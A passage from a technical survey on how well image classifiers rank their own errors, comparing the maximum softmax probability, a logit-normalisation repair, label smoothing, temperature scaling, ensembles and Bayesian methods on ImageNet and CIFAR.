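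| EfficientNet-B4 | 83.4% | 0.822 | 0.877 | 0.298 | 0.165 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.1% | 0.850 | 0.882 | 0.253 | 0.155 |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 84.4% | 0.825 | 0.879 | 0.297 | 0.159 |
| EfficientNet-V2-XL | 85.6% | 0.773 | 0.874 | 0.440 | 0.169 |
| ViT-L/16-384 | 87.1% | 0.885 | no gain | 0.147 | no gain |

EfficientNet-V2-XL improves the most, with its normalised AURC falling by 62%. Of the 84 classifiers, 58 improve by at least 0.01. The same pattern appeared in smaller tests on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of cat and dog breeds.

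The other 26 classifiers include AlexNet, all eight VGG networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, which are older designs with at most 74% accuracy. They also include ViT-L/16-384 and two ViTs that rank their errors well without the repair, so low accuracy does not explain why the repair is unnecessary.

The ResNet results suggest that the training recipe matters more than the architecture. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 gain nothing, while the normalised AURC of ResNet-50 falls from 0.322 to 0.168. This ResNet-50 has 80.8% accuracy, well above the 76% that Hesse and colleagues measured for a ResNet-50 in their calibration survey, so its developers probably used a newer recipe.

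For some networks the normalised logit is worse than the MSP, so the fallback in the fourth step is essential. Using the normalised logit would raise the normalised AURC of SqueezeNet 1.0, a small network with 58.1% accuracy, from 0.234 to 0.275. Cattelan and Silva count such losses as zero in the average gains they report, because they assume a user would notice the problem on held-out images and keep the MSP.

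The repair does little to improve calibration. Putting the normalised logits through a softmax gives an average ECE of 0.108, compared with 0.131 for the plain MSP and 0.030 for ordinary temperature scaling. A user who needs both a probability and a ranking can use temperature scaling for the first and the repair for the second, since both use the same logits and neither changes the prediction.

### How much data it needs, and what happens under shift

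The repair has only one setting, $p$, so tuning it takes few labelled images. On ImageNet, fewer than 500 were enough to come close to the best possible result. Reducing the tuning set from 5,000 images to 500 lowered the average gain in normalised AURC from 0.069 to 0.067. The version with a softmax also has a temperature to fit, and its average gain fell from 0.068 to 0.058 with the same reduction.

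Setting $p = 5$ for every network worked almost as well as tuning $p$ for each one, with an average gain of 0.068, while $p = 2$ gave only 0.015. A fixed $p$ could be useful for more accurate classifiers. On 500 images, a classifier with 99% accuracy would make about five errors, too few to choose among eleven values of $p$, compared with about 100 errors at 80% accuracy. Its user could set $p = 5$ but would still need enough errors to check that the new score beats the MSP. No classifier in the study was accurate enough to test a fixed $p$ in this setting.

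The value of $p$ chosen on ordinary images also works on changed ones. Cattelan and Silva tuned $p$ on the usual validation images, then tested the classifiers on ImageNet-V2, the set of newly collected photographs, and on 15 kinds of corruption from ImageNet-C. Networks that the repair had helped on ordinary images gained by similar amounts on ImageNet-V2.

The ResNet-50 can get back to its original accuracy of 80.8% on shifted data by rejecting the images with the lowest confidence scores. On ImageNet-V2, where its accuracy drops to 69.8%, it could keep 76.2% of the images with the MSP and 78.7% with the repaired score. At the second of five levels of corruption, where its accuracy is 58.9%, it could keep 52.3% with the MSP and 58.6% with the repaired score.

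Even with the repaired score, ranking gets worse under distribution shift. The decline matches the loss of accuracy. A classifier whose accuracy has dropped to 70% on changed images ranks its errors about as well as one with 70% accuracy on ordinary images. By contrast, a calibration correction fitted on ordinary images can do harm on changed ones.

### Label smoothing as a cause

Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, tested whether label smoothing damages the ranking of errors. They trained a ResNet-50 and a small ViT to classify ImageNet images, and a third network to assign a class to every pixel of street scenes. They trained each network from scratch and changed only the amount of smoothing, $\alpha$, between runs. They avoided image mixing, which also softens the labels and would have confounded the comparison.

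Smoothing worsened the ranking in all three cases, and more smoothing worsened it further. At full coverage the smoothed networks sometimes made slightly fewer errors than the unsmoothed ones, but they soon did worse as coverage fell. To keep the error rate within 1%, every smoothed ImageNet network had to decline nearly all images. In one street scene, both the smoothed and the unsmoothed network misclassified part of a pavement as road, but the unsmoothed network assigned that region low confidence and the smoothed one assigned it high confidence.

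Smoothing treats all images alike, so if the network fitted its targets perfectly, every confidence would fall but their order would stay the same. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 1,000 classes, such a network would report about 0.855 instead of 0.95, and 0.54 instead of 0.60. The damage to the ranking must therefore come from images that the network has not fitted well.

Xia and colleagues look for the explanation in the gradients, which determine how far each training step moves each logit. For cross-entropy, the gradient for a logit is the predicted probability minus the target, and a positive gradient pushes the logit down. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the network gives to its predicted class, and let $c$ be 1 if that class matches the label and 0 if it does not. The gradients for the predicted class are then

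$$\text{without smoothing: } \pi - c, \qquad \text{with smoothing: } \pi - (1-\alpha)\,c - \frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

Subtracting the first from the second leaves $\alpha(c - 1/K)$. If the prediction for an image has a probability $P_{\text{error}}$ of being wrong, the average of this difference is

$$\text{extra downward push} = \alpha\left(1 - P_{\text{error}} - \frac{1}{K}\right).$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 1,000 classes, the extra downward push on the top logit is 0.0999 if the prediction is certain to be right, 0.0499 if it has an even chance, and 0.0099 if it is 90% likely to be wrong. Smoothing lowers the top logit most when the prediction is likely to be right and hardly at all when it is probably wrong. Correct predictions therefore lose more confidence than wrong ones, and the two groups become harder to separate.

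The same argument may explain why normalisation helps. Smoothing leaves correct predictions with a top logit that is too low compared with that of wrong ones. Dividing by the norm reduces the advantage of a large top logit, which offsets the imbalance. In experiments by Xia and colleagues, normalisation recovered most of the error-ranking performance lost through smoothing.

The gradient argument describes the direction of single training steps but does not prove where training ends up. Xia and colleagues call it a potential explanation. Their experiments are stronger evidence, because only the amount of smoothing differed between runs. A ResNet-50 trained with a simple recipe like theirs typically reaches about 76% accuracy, so the controlled evidence comes from networks much less accurate than the best ones.

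For those better networks, the evidence against label smoothing is circumstantial. Xia and colleagues note that many of the badly ranking networks in the two large surveys had been trained with it, and that it is so common on ImageNet that papers often fail to mention it. But the settings that Galil and colleagues list for their ViT recipes do not fit this explanation well. All three successful recipes used label smoothing with $\alpha = 0.1$. The only recipe without it was unsuccessful, although that recipe mixed training images, which also softens the labels.

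One of these successful recipes is very close to the controlled experiment in which smoothing damaged a small ViT. Both trained ViTs from scratch with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for solutions where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. Smoothing may have harmed the successful ViTs too, and some other part of the recipe may have more than made up for it. The list also gives only one smoothing value per recipe, so smoothing may not have applied to every stage of training. Label smoothing can clearly damage a ranking, but its presence in a recipe does not reliably predict a bad one.

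### Does higher accuracy bring worse error detection?

With the MSP as the score, a more accurate classifier can easily appear worse at ranking its own errors. In the table of eight classifiers, EfficientNet-V2-XL is 14 points more accurate than VGG16, but its AUROC is 0.773, compared with 0.866 for VGG16. After the repair, EfficientNet-V2-XL has a slightly higher AUROC than VGG16.

The eight EfficientNet models, B0 to B7, allow a cleaner comparison because they belong to one family. Their accuracy rises steadily from 77.7% to 84.1%. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC, computed from the published values, is about −0.1 with the MSP and 0.98 after the repair. At least in this family, the larger networks contained the information needed to rank their errors better, but the MSP did not reflect it.

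Cattelan and Silva conclude that, after the repair, accuracy almost entirely determines how well a classifier performs in selective classification. Their main evidence is a rank correlation between accuracy and AURC that is close to 1 in absolute value. Part of this correlation is expected, because AURC depends heavily on accuracy. But the largest coverage at which a classifier reaches a fixed selective accuracy also closely tracks accuracy, and normalised AURC improves with accuracy too.

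Some differences between equally accurate networks remain. ViT-B/16-SAM has an AURC of 0.0488 at 80.2% accuracy, and the ResNet-50 matches that AURC only after the repair and with 80.8% accuracy. The ViT's better ranking is therefore equivalent to a little over half a point of accuracy. This is small enough to support choosing the more accurate network and repairing its score, rather than accepting a less accurate one because its MSP ranks errors better.

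As on CIFAR-10, however, a better ranking does not necessarily make alarms more reliable. From EfficientNet-B0 to B7, the repaired AUROC rises from 0.870 to 0.882, but the error rate falls from 22% to 16%. If scores follow normal distributions, as in the earlier calculations, and the threshold catches 80% of errors, the share of alarms that flag actual errors falls from about 50% to 43%. The most accurate classifier in the study has 88.6% accuracy, so it is an open question whether the ranking keeps improving beyond that.

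## How far a confidence score falls short of a perfect ranking

Even the best confidence scores on ImageNet are far from a perfect ranking. ViT-L/16-384, the classifier with the highest AUROC in the survey of 523, has 87.1% accuracy and can classify 61.9% of the images at a 2% error rate. If all its errors had lower scores than its correct predictions, it could classify 88.9% at the same error rate. Rabanser and Papernot ask what causes this kind of shortfall and which methods reduce it. Their results are relevant to a dispute over whether better calibration also makes errors easier to detect.

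### The perfect-ranking bound

With a perfect ranking, the classifier accepts only correct predictions until coverage equals its accuracy $a$, and only errors after that. The accuracy among accepted predictions at coverage $c$ is then

$$\text{best}(c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a \\ a/c & \text{if } c > a \end{cases}$$

| Coverage | Best selective accuracy, a = 0.8 | Best selective accuracy, a = 0.99 |
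|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 88.9% | 100% |
| 99% | 80.8% | 100% |
| 100% | 80% | 99% |

With a perfect ranking, the 80% classifier could avoid every error by declining 20% of the images, and the 99% classifier by declining 1%. The more realistic detector from the false-alarm example flags 80% of errors and 10% of correct predictions, so it would decline 10.7% of the 99% classifier's images.

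The gap is the difference between this bound and the selective accuracy that a classifier really has:

$$\Delta(c) = \text{best}(c) - \text{selective accuracy}(c)$$

The excess AURC (E-AURC) is the gap between the selective accuracy of a perfect ranking and that of the confidence score, integrated over all coverages. In the opening example of ten predictions, the score's selective accuracy at 80% coverage is 0.875 and a perfect ranking's is 1, so the gap there is 0.125.

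For a very accurate classifier, lost coverage is more informative than the gap, which can be small even when the score ranks images poorly. Even a random score has a gap of at most $1-a$, and the area under the gap is $-a \ln a$, which falls from about 0.18 at 80% accuracy to 0.01 at 99%. The detector above has a gap of only 0.22 percentage points, although it declines over ten times as many images as a perfect ranking would.

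### Five sources of the gap

Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to five sources, which they define using two probabilities for each image $x$. The first, $q(x)$, is the probability that the classifier's answer matches the label, and the second, $m(x)$, is the highest probability of matching it that any answer could have. For example, if annotators would label a picture of an ox and a barn "ox" 60% of the time and "barn" 40% of the time, $m(x)$ is 0.6. For a classifier that answers "barn", $q(x)$ is 0.4.

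Let $A_c$ be the images that the classifier accepts at coverage $c$, and $A_c^*$ the equally large set of images with the highest $q(x)$.

| Source | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise | $\mathbb{E}[1-m(x) \mid A_c]$ | How often even the best answer would miss the label |
| Limits of the model | $\mathbb{E}[m(x)-q(x) \mid A_c]$ | How much worse the classifier's answers are than the best ones |
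| Ranking error | $\mathbb{E}[q(x) \mid A_c^*] - \mathbb{E}[q(x) \mid A_c]$ | Accuracy lost by accepting the wrong images |
| Sampling noise | $C\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$ | Chance variation on $n$ test images, at confidence $1-\delta$, with $C$ a constant |
| Optimisation and shift | $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}} + \varepsilon_{\text{shift}}$ | Training that stops short of the lowest loss, and images unlike the training images |

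For the ox and the barn, label noise contributes 0.4 and the model 0.2. The claim is that, with high probability, the measured gap is at most the sum of all five terms.

The proof starts by adding and subtracting the accuracy on $A_c^*$:

$$\Delta(c) = \bigl(\text{best}(c) - \mathbb{E}[q \mid A_c^*]\bigr) + \bigl(\mathbb{E}[q \mid A_c^*] - \mathbb{E}[q \mid A_c]\bigr)$$

The second bracket is the ranking error. In the first bracket, $\text{best}(c)$ is at most 1 and accuracy on $A_c^*$ is at least as high as on $A_c$, so the bracket is at most $1 - \mathbb{E}[q \mid A_c]$, which equals the noise term plus the model term. Hoeffding's inequality then bounds the difference between averages over a finite test set and averages over the whole population.

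This proof needs the table's definition of the model term. Rabanser and Papernot define it differently, for two classes, as the average distance between $q(x)$ and the probability that the label is class 1. That distance is zero whenever the classifier answers "class 1", even if that answer is probably wrong, so their inequality can fail. Suppose every image has a 20% chance of being class 1 and the classifier always answers "class 1". Its accuracy is 20%, so the gap at 10% coverage is 0.8. Label noise contributes 0.2, and the other two population terms are zero. The model term is 0.6 under the table's definition, which brings the sum to 0.8, but zero under Rabanser and Papernot's, which leaves the sum at 0.2, below the gap.

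### How tight and how separable the terms are

Even with that correction, the formula counts ranking error twice. At any coverage up to $a$, the gap is exactly $1 - \mathbb{E}[q \mid A_c]$, so the noise and model terms already account for all of it. For example, a classifier with 90% accuracy, no label noise and a random score has a gap of 0.1 at 50% coverage, and a perfect ranking would close it. But the model and ranking terms are each 0.1, so the formula gives 0.2.

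Measuring the noise and model terms on $A_c^*$ instead of $A_c$ removes the double counting. The three terms then add up exactly to the gap at any coverage up to $a$. In the example, the model term becomes zero and ranking error accounts for the whole 0.1.

The proof also allows for more sampling noise than necessary. With 50,000 test images and 95% confidence, it allows an error of 0.7 percentage points in each average it estimates. For a classifier with 99% accuracy, a random score has a gap of one point, so the allowance is most of that gap. It is this large because Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for how rare errors are. The standard error of a 1% error rate on 50,000 images is only about 0.04 points.

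Optimisation and shift are not really separate sources, because poor training increases the model term or the ranking term, and so do unfamiliar images if those terms are measured on the images in use. The fifth term is needed only when the other terms are estimated from different data.

The terms are also hard to measure. ImageNet has one original label per image, which is not enough to estimate $m(x)$ or $q(x)$. Rabanser and Papernot therefore test the sources indirectly. On versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that several people had relabelled, selective accuracy was lower on the images they disagreed about most. Larger networks had smaller gaps on CIFAR-100 and on Stanford Cars, which contains photographs of 196 car models. Gaps widened on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on tissue slides from a hospital outside the training data.

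All these results are in the expected direction, but none isolates a single source of the gap. Images that people disagree about are probably harder for the network too, and larger networks are more accurate, which reduces the gap even for a random score. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that the terms interact. For instance, using a larger network can improve both the answers and their ranking.

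### Which source should dominate at high accuracy

Label noise should account for a growing share of the gap as accuracy rises. This is an inference, because no experiment has measured the terms for a classifier with 99% accuracy on ImageNet. At full coverage, the noise and model terms add up to the error rate, and a better classifier can reduce the model term to zero without reducing the noise term. CIFAR-10 may be close to the point where only label noise remains, since its best classifier makes about as many errors as there are wrong labels.

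Label noise widens the gap more when it can't be predicted from the image. For example, the best possible classifier could have 99% accuracy on each of two datasets. In the first, every label has a 1% chance of being a clerical error. No score can predict these errors, so the gap is one percentage point at every coverage up to 99%. In the second, 98% of the images are clear and the other 2% are equally likely to have either of two labels. A good score can rank the ambiguous images last, so there is no gap up to 98% coverage and a gap of only half a point at 99%.

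ImageNet probably has both kinds of noise. Pictures with several objects, for example, are visible toss-ups, which a score can learn to rank low.

### Four scores on CIFAR-100

To find out which methods reduce the gap, Rabanser and Papernot compared four scores on three architectures: a small network with two convolutional layers, a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-50. Networks like these typically have at most about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-100. The scores were

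- the maximum softmax probability (MSP),
- the MSP after temperature scaling,
- the confidence of a network with self-adaptive training, which adjusts doubtful labels during training and adds a class for declining to answer,
- the averaged confidence of an ensemble of five separately trained networks.

Temperature scaling lowered expected calibration error (ECE) on all three architectures but barely changed the gap to a perfect ranking (E-AURC). Self-adaptive training improved both a little. Ensembles reduced the gap most, with an E-AURC of 0.065 and an ECE of 0.019 for the small network. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10 and Stanford Cars. Part of the ensembles' advantage may come from higher accuracy, which lowers E-AURC regardless of how the ranking changes.

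Rabanser and Papernot conclude that a method has to reorder predictions to reduce the gap, and that calibration rarely does so. The first claim is true by definition, because selective accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Whether calibration reorders predictions depends on the calibration method.

### Which corrections can reorder predictions

A score can be well calibrated on average and still rank badly, although there is good reason to expect calibration to help. If the softmax gave the exact probability of every class for every image, the MSP would be the best possible score, a result that Cattelan and Silva trace to work by Chow in 1970.

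Some corrections pass the finished confidence score through an increasing function. If the function is strictly increasing, as in the strictly increasing form of isotonic regression, the predictions stay in the same order, so AUROC, AURC and the gap don't change. A function with flat steps can only lose information. Histogram binning, for example, gives all predictions in a confidence band the same score, so a threshold can no longer separate them.

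Temperature scaling acts earlier, on the logits, and can change the order when there are at least three classes. With the logits sorted from largest to smallest, the MSP at temperature $T$ is

$$\text{MSP}_T = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_1 - z_2)/T} + \dots + e^{-(z_1 - z_K)/T}}$$

With two classes, the MSP depends only on the lead $z_1 - z_2$ and the temperature, and a larger lead means a higher MSP at every temperature. With three, one image can have the larger lead over its second class while another has the larger lead over its third, so which image has the higher MSP can depend on the temperature. The table uses an example from Rabanser and Papernot, with a constant added to each image's logits to make them easier to read, which does not affect the softmax.

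| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 1, 0, 0 | 3, 2.9, 0 |
| MSP at T = 0.5 | 0.787 | 0.549 |
| MSP at T = 1 | 0.576 | 0.512 |
| MSP at T = 3 | 0.411 | 0.428 |

Changing the softmax temperature $T$ can change which of two images has the higher confidence. In a three-class example, image A has one logit clearly above two equal ones, while image B has two nearly equal logits and a third far below them. At low temperatures, B ranks below A because its top two logits are so close, and its third class has little effect. At high temperatures, all the classes affect the confidence, and B ranks above A because its third logit is so low. The ranking approaches that of the margin between the two largest logits as $T$ approaches zero, and that of the largest logit minus the mean logit as $T$ grows very large.

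The effect of such swaps depends on how many pairs of images change order between a temperature of 1 and the fitted one, which can be a large number with a thousand classes. Rabanser and Papernot argue that the swaps affect a vanishingly small share of images, because two images have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. This understates the effect. A and B have equal confidence only at a temperature of about 1.7, but B stays ahead of A at every higher temperature.

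### What happens on ImageNet

Temperature scaling improved AUROC for most of the 523 ImageNet classifiers that Galil and colleagues tested, but made it worse for some. AUROC tended to rise for networks with a fitted temperature below 1 and fall for those with a temperature above 1. Scaling closed most of the gap between the classifiers with the worst AUROC and the middling ones.

This is consistent with networks being underconfident and giving too much probability to unlikely classes. A temperature below 1 suppresses those classes and brings the ranking closer to the one the margin gives. Underconfidence may also explain the weak effect on CIFAR-100, where plainly trained networks tend instead to be overconfident and need a temperature above 1, which moves the ranking away from the margin's. Rabanser and Papernot did not test this explanation.

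Cattelan and Silva compared the usual temperature, chosen to minimise cross-entropy, with one chosen to minimise AURC. The table gives normalised AURC, where lower is better.

| Classifier | Top-1 accuracy | No scaling | T chosen for likelihood | T chosen for AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-V2-XL | 85.6% | 0.440 | 0.351 | 0.196 |
| VGG16 | 71.6% | 0.184 | 0.185 | 0.184 |

For EfficientNet-V2-XL, the right temperature removes more than half of the normalised gap without any new information about the image. Fitting the temperature for likelihood achieves little more than a third of that improvement. VGG16 does not improve with either temperature. Across 84 classifiers, the average gain was 0.037 when fitting for likelihood and 0.058 when fitting for AURC, counting only gains above 0.01.

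Temperature scaling can improve error detection considerably, but this is usually a side effect of fitting the temperature for another purpose. Someone who wants a good ranking should choose the temperature that ranks best and compare its results with those at a temperature of 1. The chosen temperature may leave the confidences badly calibrated, so reported probabilities need a separate temperature.

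### Calibration during training

The strongest evidence that calibration does harm comes from methods that change how the network is trained. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested several of these methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*. The table shows results for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, with accuracies calculated from the published AURC and E-AURC. Focal loss, in the last row, gives less weight to training images that the network already classifies confidently.

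| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Errors accepted when accepting 95% of correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | about 94% | 0.908 | 45.0% |
| Mixup | about 94% | 0.869 | 41.2% |
| Label smoothing | about 94% | 0.819 | 44.8% |
| Focal loss | about 93% | 0.907 | 45.9% |

Label smoothing lowered AUROC the most, and it also lowered it by 0.06 to 0.08 in three other architectures on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, where the same ResNet had about 72% accuracy, AUROC fell less, from 0.850 to 0.829. Zhu and colleagues explain that when these methods reduce overconfidence by lowering average confidence to the level of accuracy, they also bring the confidences of correct and wrong predictions closer together.

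The last column shows that, at a lenient threshold, label smoothing lets through no more errors than ordinary training, and mixup lets through fewer. AUROC still falls because more of the errors that get through have scores as high as the most trusted correct predictions. This would hardly affect a user who declines only a few images, but one who needs a very low error rate would lose a lot of coverage.

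These results do not contradict the gains on ImageNet. Label smoothing and mixup change what the network learns, whereas temperature scaling adjusts a single number after training. Zhu and colleagues also found that temperature scaling failed to improve error detection, but they worked mostly with CIFAR networks. Their only ImageNet network was a ResNet-18, an older design that also gains nothing from the logit repair.

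Calibration and ranking can also improve together. Zhu and colleagues report improvements in both after combining two training methods that look for flat minima, the stable solutions that sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) also targets. Some of the ViTs whose confidence scores rank best on ImageNet were trained with SAM. A follow-up, *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024), finds that many methods for out-of-distribution detection also do harm, so a score that is good at spotting unfamiliar images may be worse at spotting errors on familiar ones.

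## Ensembles and Bayesian methods compared with plain softmax

Ensembles and Bayesian methods combine the outputs of several models. Ensembles usually make a classifier more accurate, but on ImageNet most of these methods rank errors only about as well as the maximum softmax probability (MSP) of a single network. The most direct evidence is *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024), which uses a ResNet-50 with 78.5% top-1 accuracy. Evidence from more accurate classifiers comes from easier datasets.

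### Ambiguous images and missing knowledge

A classifier's prediction may be uncertain because the image is ambiguous, for example when it shows both an ox and a barn. More training data would not remove this aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the classifier has learned from too few similar images, for example of a rare dog breed, and more data or a better model could reduce it.

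A softmax probability of 0.6 for "husky" may mean that the picture is blurred or that the network has learned little about huskies, and a single output does not show which. Comparing several models that all fit the training data might reveal the difference. If the training data determine how ambiguous an image is, the models should all give similar probabilities. If the data do not determine this, each model extrapolates in its own way, and the probabilities should differ.

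The usual way to measure this uses entropy, $H(\pi) = -\sum_k \pi_k \log \pi_k$, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes. For $M$ models with probabilities $\pi^{(1)}, \dots, \pi^{(M)}$ and average $\bar\pi$,

$$\underbrace{H(\bar\pi)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(\pi^{(m)})}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The last term, the mutual information, measures how much the models disagree. It is zero if they all give the same probabilities. The table shows the formula applied to three models that classify each of two images as "husky" or "malamute".

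| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "husky", model 1 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Probability of "husky", model 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Probability of "husky", model 3 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Total uncertainty | 0.673 | 0.673 |
| Aleatoric part | 0.673 | 0.299 |
| Epistemic part | 0 | 0.374 |

Both images have the same MSP after averaging, and only the decomposition distinguishes them. The distinction may not matter for finding errors, because if the averages are well calibrated, predictions like these are wrong 40% of the time in either case. It matters more for choosing which images to label next, since new labels help with B but not with A.

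### Four methods and their costs

A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Its prediction is the average of their probabilities. The storage and the computation needed for training and prediction all grow in proportion to the number of networks. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) cites earlier experiments in which five networks clearly improved on one, but more than ten added little.

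Monte Carlo dropout uses only one network. Ordinary dropout switches off a random share of the network's activations at each training step. The Monte Carlo version also does this at prediction time and runs the network repeatedly, so each pass acts like a slightly different model. Training takes no more computation than usual, but each prediction requires many passes.

The Laplace approximation starts from a trained network and places a normal distribution around its weights. The distribution is narrow in directions where a small change in the weights would sharply increase the training loss, and wide where it would make little difference. Each random draw from this distribution gives a different model. Applying the method only to the last layer keeps the amount of computation fairly low, but memory can still be a problem. On ImageNet, one way of computing the predictions would have needed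 about 450 GB of memory, so Mucsányi and colleagues used random draws instead.

An evidential network makes a single pass and outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of class probabilities is. With two classes, the parameters (2, 2) and (200, 200) give the same average probability of 0.5, but almost any probability is plausible under (2, 2) and only values close to 0.5 are plausible under (200, 200). Prediction takes little compute, but the network needs a special training loss, which can reduce its accuracy.

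### One protocol for six datasets

Jaeger and colleagues compared confidence scores from several research fields under one protocol. Their six datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers, wildlife photographs, tissue slides and BREEDS. They trained a convolutional network and a pretrained vision transformer (ViT) on each, with accuracies from about 62% to 99%. They tested on ordinary images, corrupted images, new varieties of known classes, and images from new classes. They judged the scores by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC).

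No score from the literature consistently beat the MSP. Either the plain MSP or its average over 50 dropout passes was best or close to best on every ordinary test set and every shift except new classes. Three specialised scores that require changes to training beat the plain MSP in only 6 of 18 comparisons on ordinary test images.

The table counts how often the dropout average had a lower AURC than the plain MSP in the published results.

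| Test images | Convolutional network | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Corrupted, or new varieties of known classes | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| New classes | 6 of 11, with one tie | 7 of 11 |

Dropout helped slightly on ordinary images even at high accuracy. On CIFAR-10, where the ViT is about 98.8% accurate, dropout lowered its AURC from 0.00095 to 0.00086. But on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, dropout raised the ViT's AURC from 0.0098 to 0.0182. A change in AURC alone is not enough to tell whether dropout changed the accuracy or the ranking. At least part of the convolutional network's gain on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 came from better accuracy.

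Disagreement between the dropout passes predicted errors less well than their average did. On ordinary test images, mutual information, which measures this disagreement, had a lower AURC than the averaged MSP in only 1 of 12 comparisons. Mutual information should have had an advantage under distribution shift, where the network lacks knowledge, but Jaeger and colleagues found no consistent sign of one. Their benchmark did not include deep ensembles, the Laplace approximation or evidential networks.

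### Eighteen methods on ImageNet

Mucsányi and colleagues benchmarked 18 methods on ImageNet, all built on the same pretrained ResNet-50. For the 12 methods that produce a range of plausible probabilities, they split the uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. The rank correlation between the two parts ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 across these methods, so an image with high aleatoric uncertainty nearly always had high epistemic uncertainty too. A second decomposition formula separated the two parts no better.

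Some correlation is unavoidable because ImageNet has fewer training images of the kinds that tend to be ambiguous. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45, so most of the correlation comes from the methods. Pairing plain softmax with a separate score based on distances between features reduced it to 0.15.

Most methods also predicted whether an answer was correct about as well as plain softmax, with an AUROC within 0.014 of it. The two evidential methods did considerably better, but their classifiers were less accurate, and the advantage disappeared when accuracy was similar. Ding and colleagues showed with an artificial example that AUROC can rise as a classifier gets worse, and this looks like a real case of that problem.

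Mucsányi and colleagues call performance on such tasks saturated. Part of their evidence is the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, which exceeded 0.91 for every method except the feature-distance score. Only a few methods beat plain softmax on this measure. But a classifier with 78.5% accuracy would score about 0.975 if it ranked every correct prediction above every error, so a method just above 0.91 could still gain about 0.06. "Saturated" therefore means that the methods have stopped improving on one another, not that they find nearly all errors.

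The best method also depends on the task. The Laplace approximation and temperature scaling ranked errors no better than plain softmax, but had a much lower expected calibration error (ECE). Results on small images are also a poor guide to results on larger ones. On 9 of 13 tasks, the rank correlation between the methods' order on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet was below 0.5.

On ImageNet, AUROC stayed almost constant as corruption increased, even when accuracy fell below 25%, whereas on CIFAR-10 it fell along with accuracy. The ImageNet result is more encouraging than Cattelan and Silva's finding that rankings got worse on changed images, although they used a different measure.

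### Better error detection or just better accuracy?

An ensemble can reduce the number of accepted errors by making fewer errors or by more reliably ranking them as more uncertain than correct predictions. *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation* (Xia and Bouganis, 2023) compared one ResNet-50 with an ensemble of two on ImageNet. With an error rate of 5% among accepted images, the single network could accept 54.2% of the images and the ensemble 57.5%. When each accepted 80% of the images, the error rate was 12.9% for the single network and 11.7% for the ensemble.

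These results alone do not separate the two effects, but they allow a rough estimate. If the scores are normally distributed, as in the earlier calculations, the four numbers imply an accuracy of about 75% for the single network and 76% for the pair, with an AUROC of about 0.89 for both. By this estimate, most of the gain comes from accuracy.

The strongest argument for ensembles may be practical. Xia and Bouganis ran the second network only on images whose confidence was close to the acceptance threshold, where its output is most likely to change the decision. This achieved 57.0% coverage with only about 20% more computation than a single network. Ensembles also detected images from unknown classes more reliably than their individual members did, whereas making a single network larger sometimes did not help.

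*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan et al., 2022) argues that a larger single network can provide the same benefits as an ensemble. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and a single wider network both had a Brier score of about 0.084, and both improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images (correlation 0.81). On changed versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, ensembles were about as accurate and as well calibrated as single networks that performed equally well on the original images.

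Abe and colleagues also tested whether disagreement among ensemble members provides extra warning on unfamiliar images. Members disagreed more on changed images than on ordinary ones, but each member was also less confident on the changed images. Among images with the same average uncertainty per member, disagreement was nearly the same for changed and ordinary images. The uncertainty of individual networks thus already seems to reflect unfamiliarity.

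An identity for the Brier score explains what disagreement does contribute:

$$\text{Brier score of the ensemble} = \text{average Brier score of its members} - \text{variance of their probabilities}$$

If "husky" is the correct label for image B in the table above, the members' Brier scores average 0.63 and the ensemble's is 0.32. The difference of 0.31 is the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over both classes. Disagreement therefore measures how much averaging improves the Brier score, but it does not guarantee a better ranking of errors.

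Abe and colleagues did not measure error ranking directly in these comparisons, so the AUROC results of Mucsányi and colleagues are more relevant. Their deep ensemble ranked errors slightly better than plain softmax, raising AUROC by at most about 0.014. The ensembles of Rabanser and Papernot closed more of the gap to a perfect ranking on CIFAR-100, but the measure they used also rewards accuracy. On current evidence, an ensemble mainly reduces the number of errors. For a network whose MSP ranks errors badly, the logit repair can raise AUROC much more, with almost no extra computation.

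### Epistemic collapse in large models

Disagreement may become even less useful as networks grow. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) describes an "epistemic uncertainty collapse", in which larger models disagree less even about unfamiliar images. Kirsch's explanation starts with ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles.

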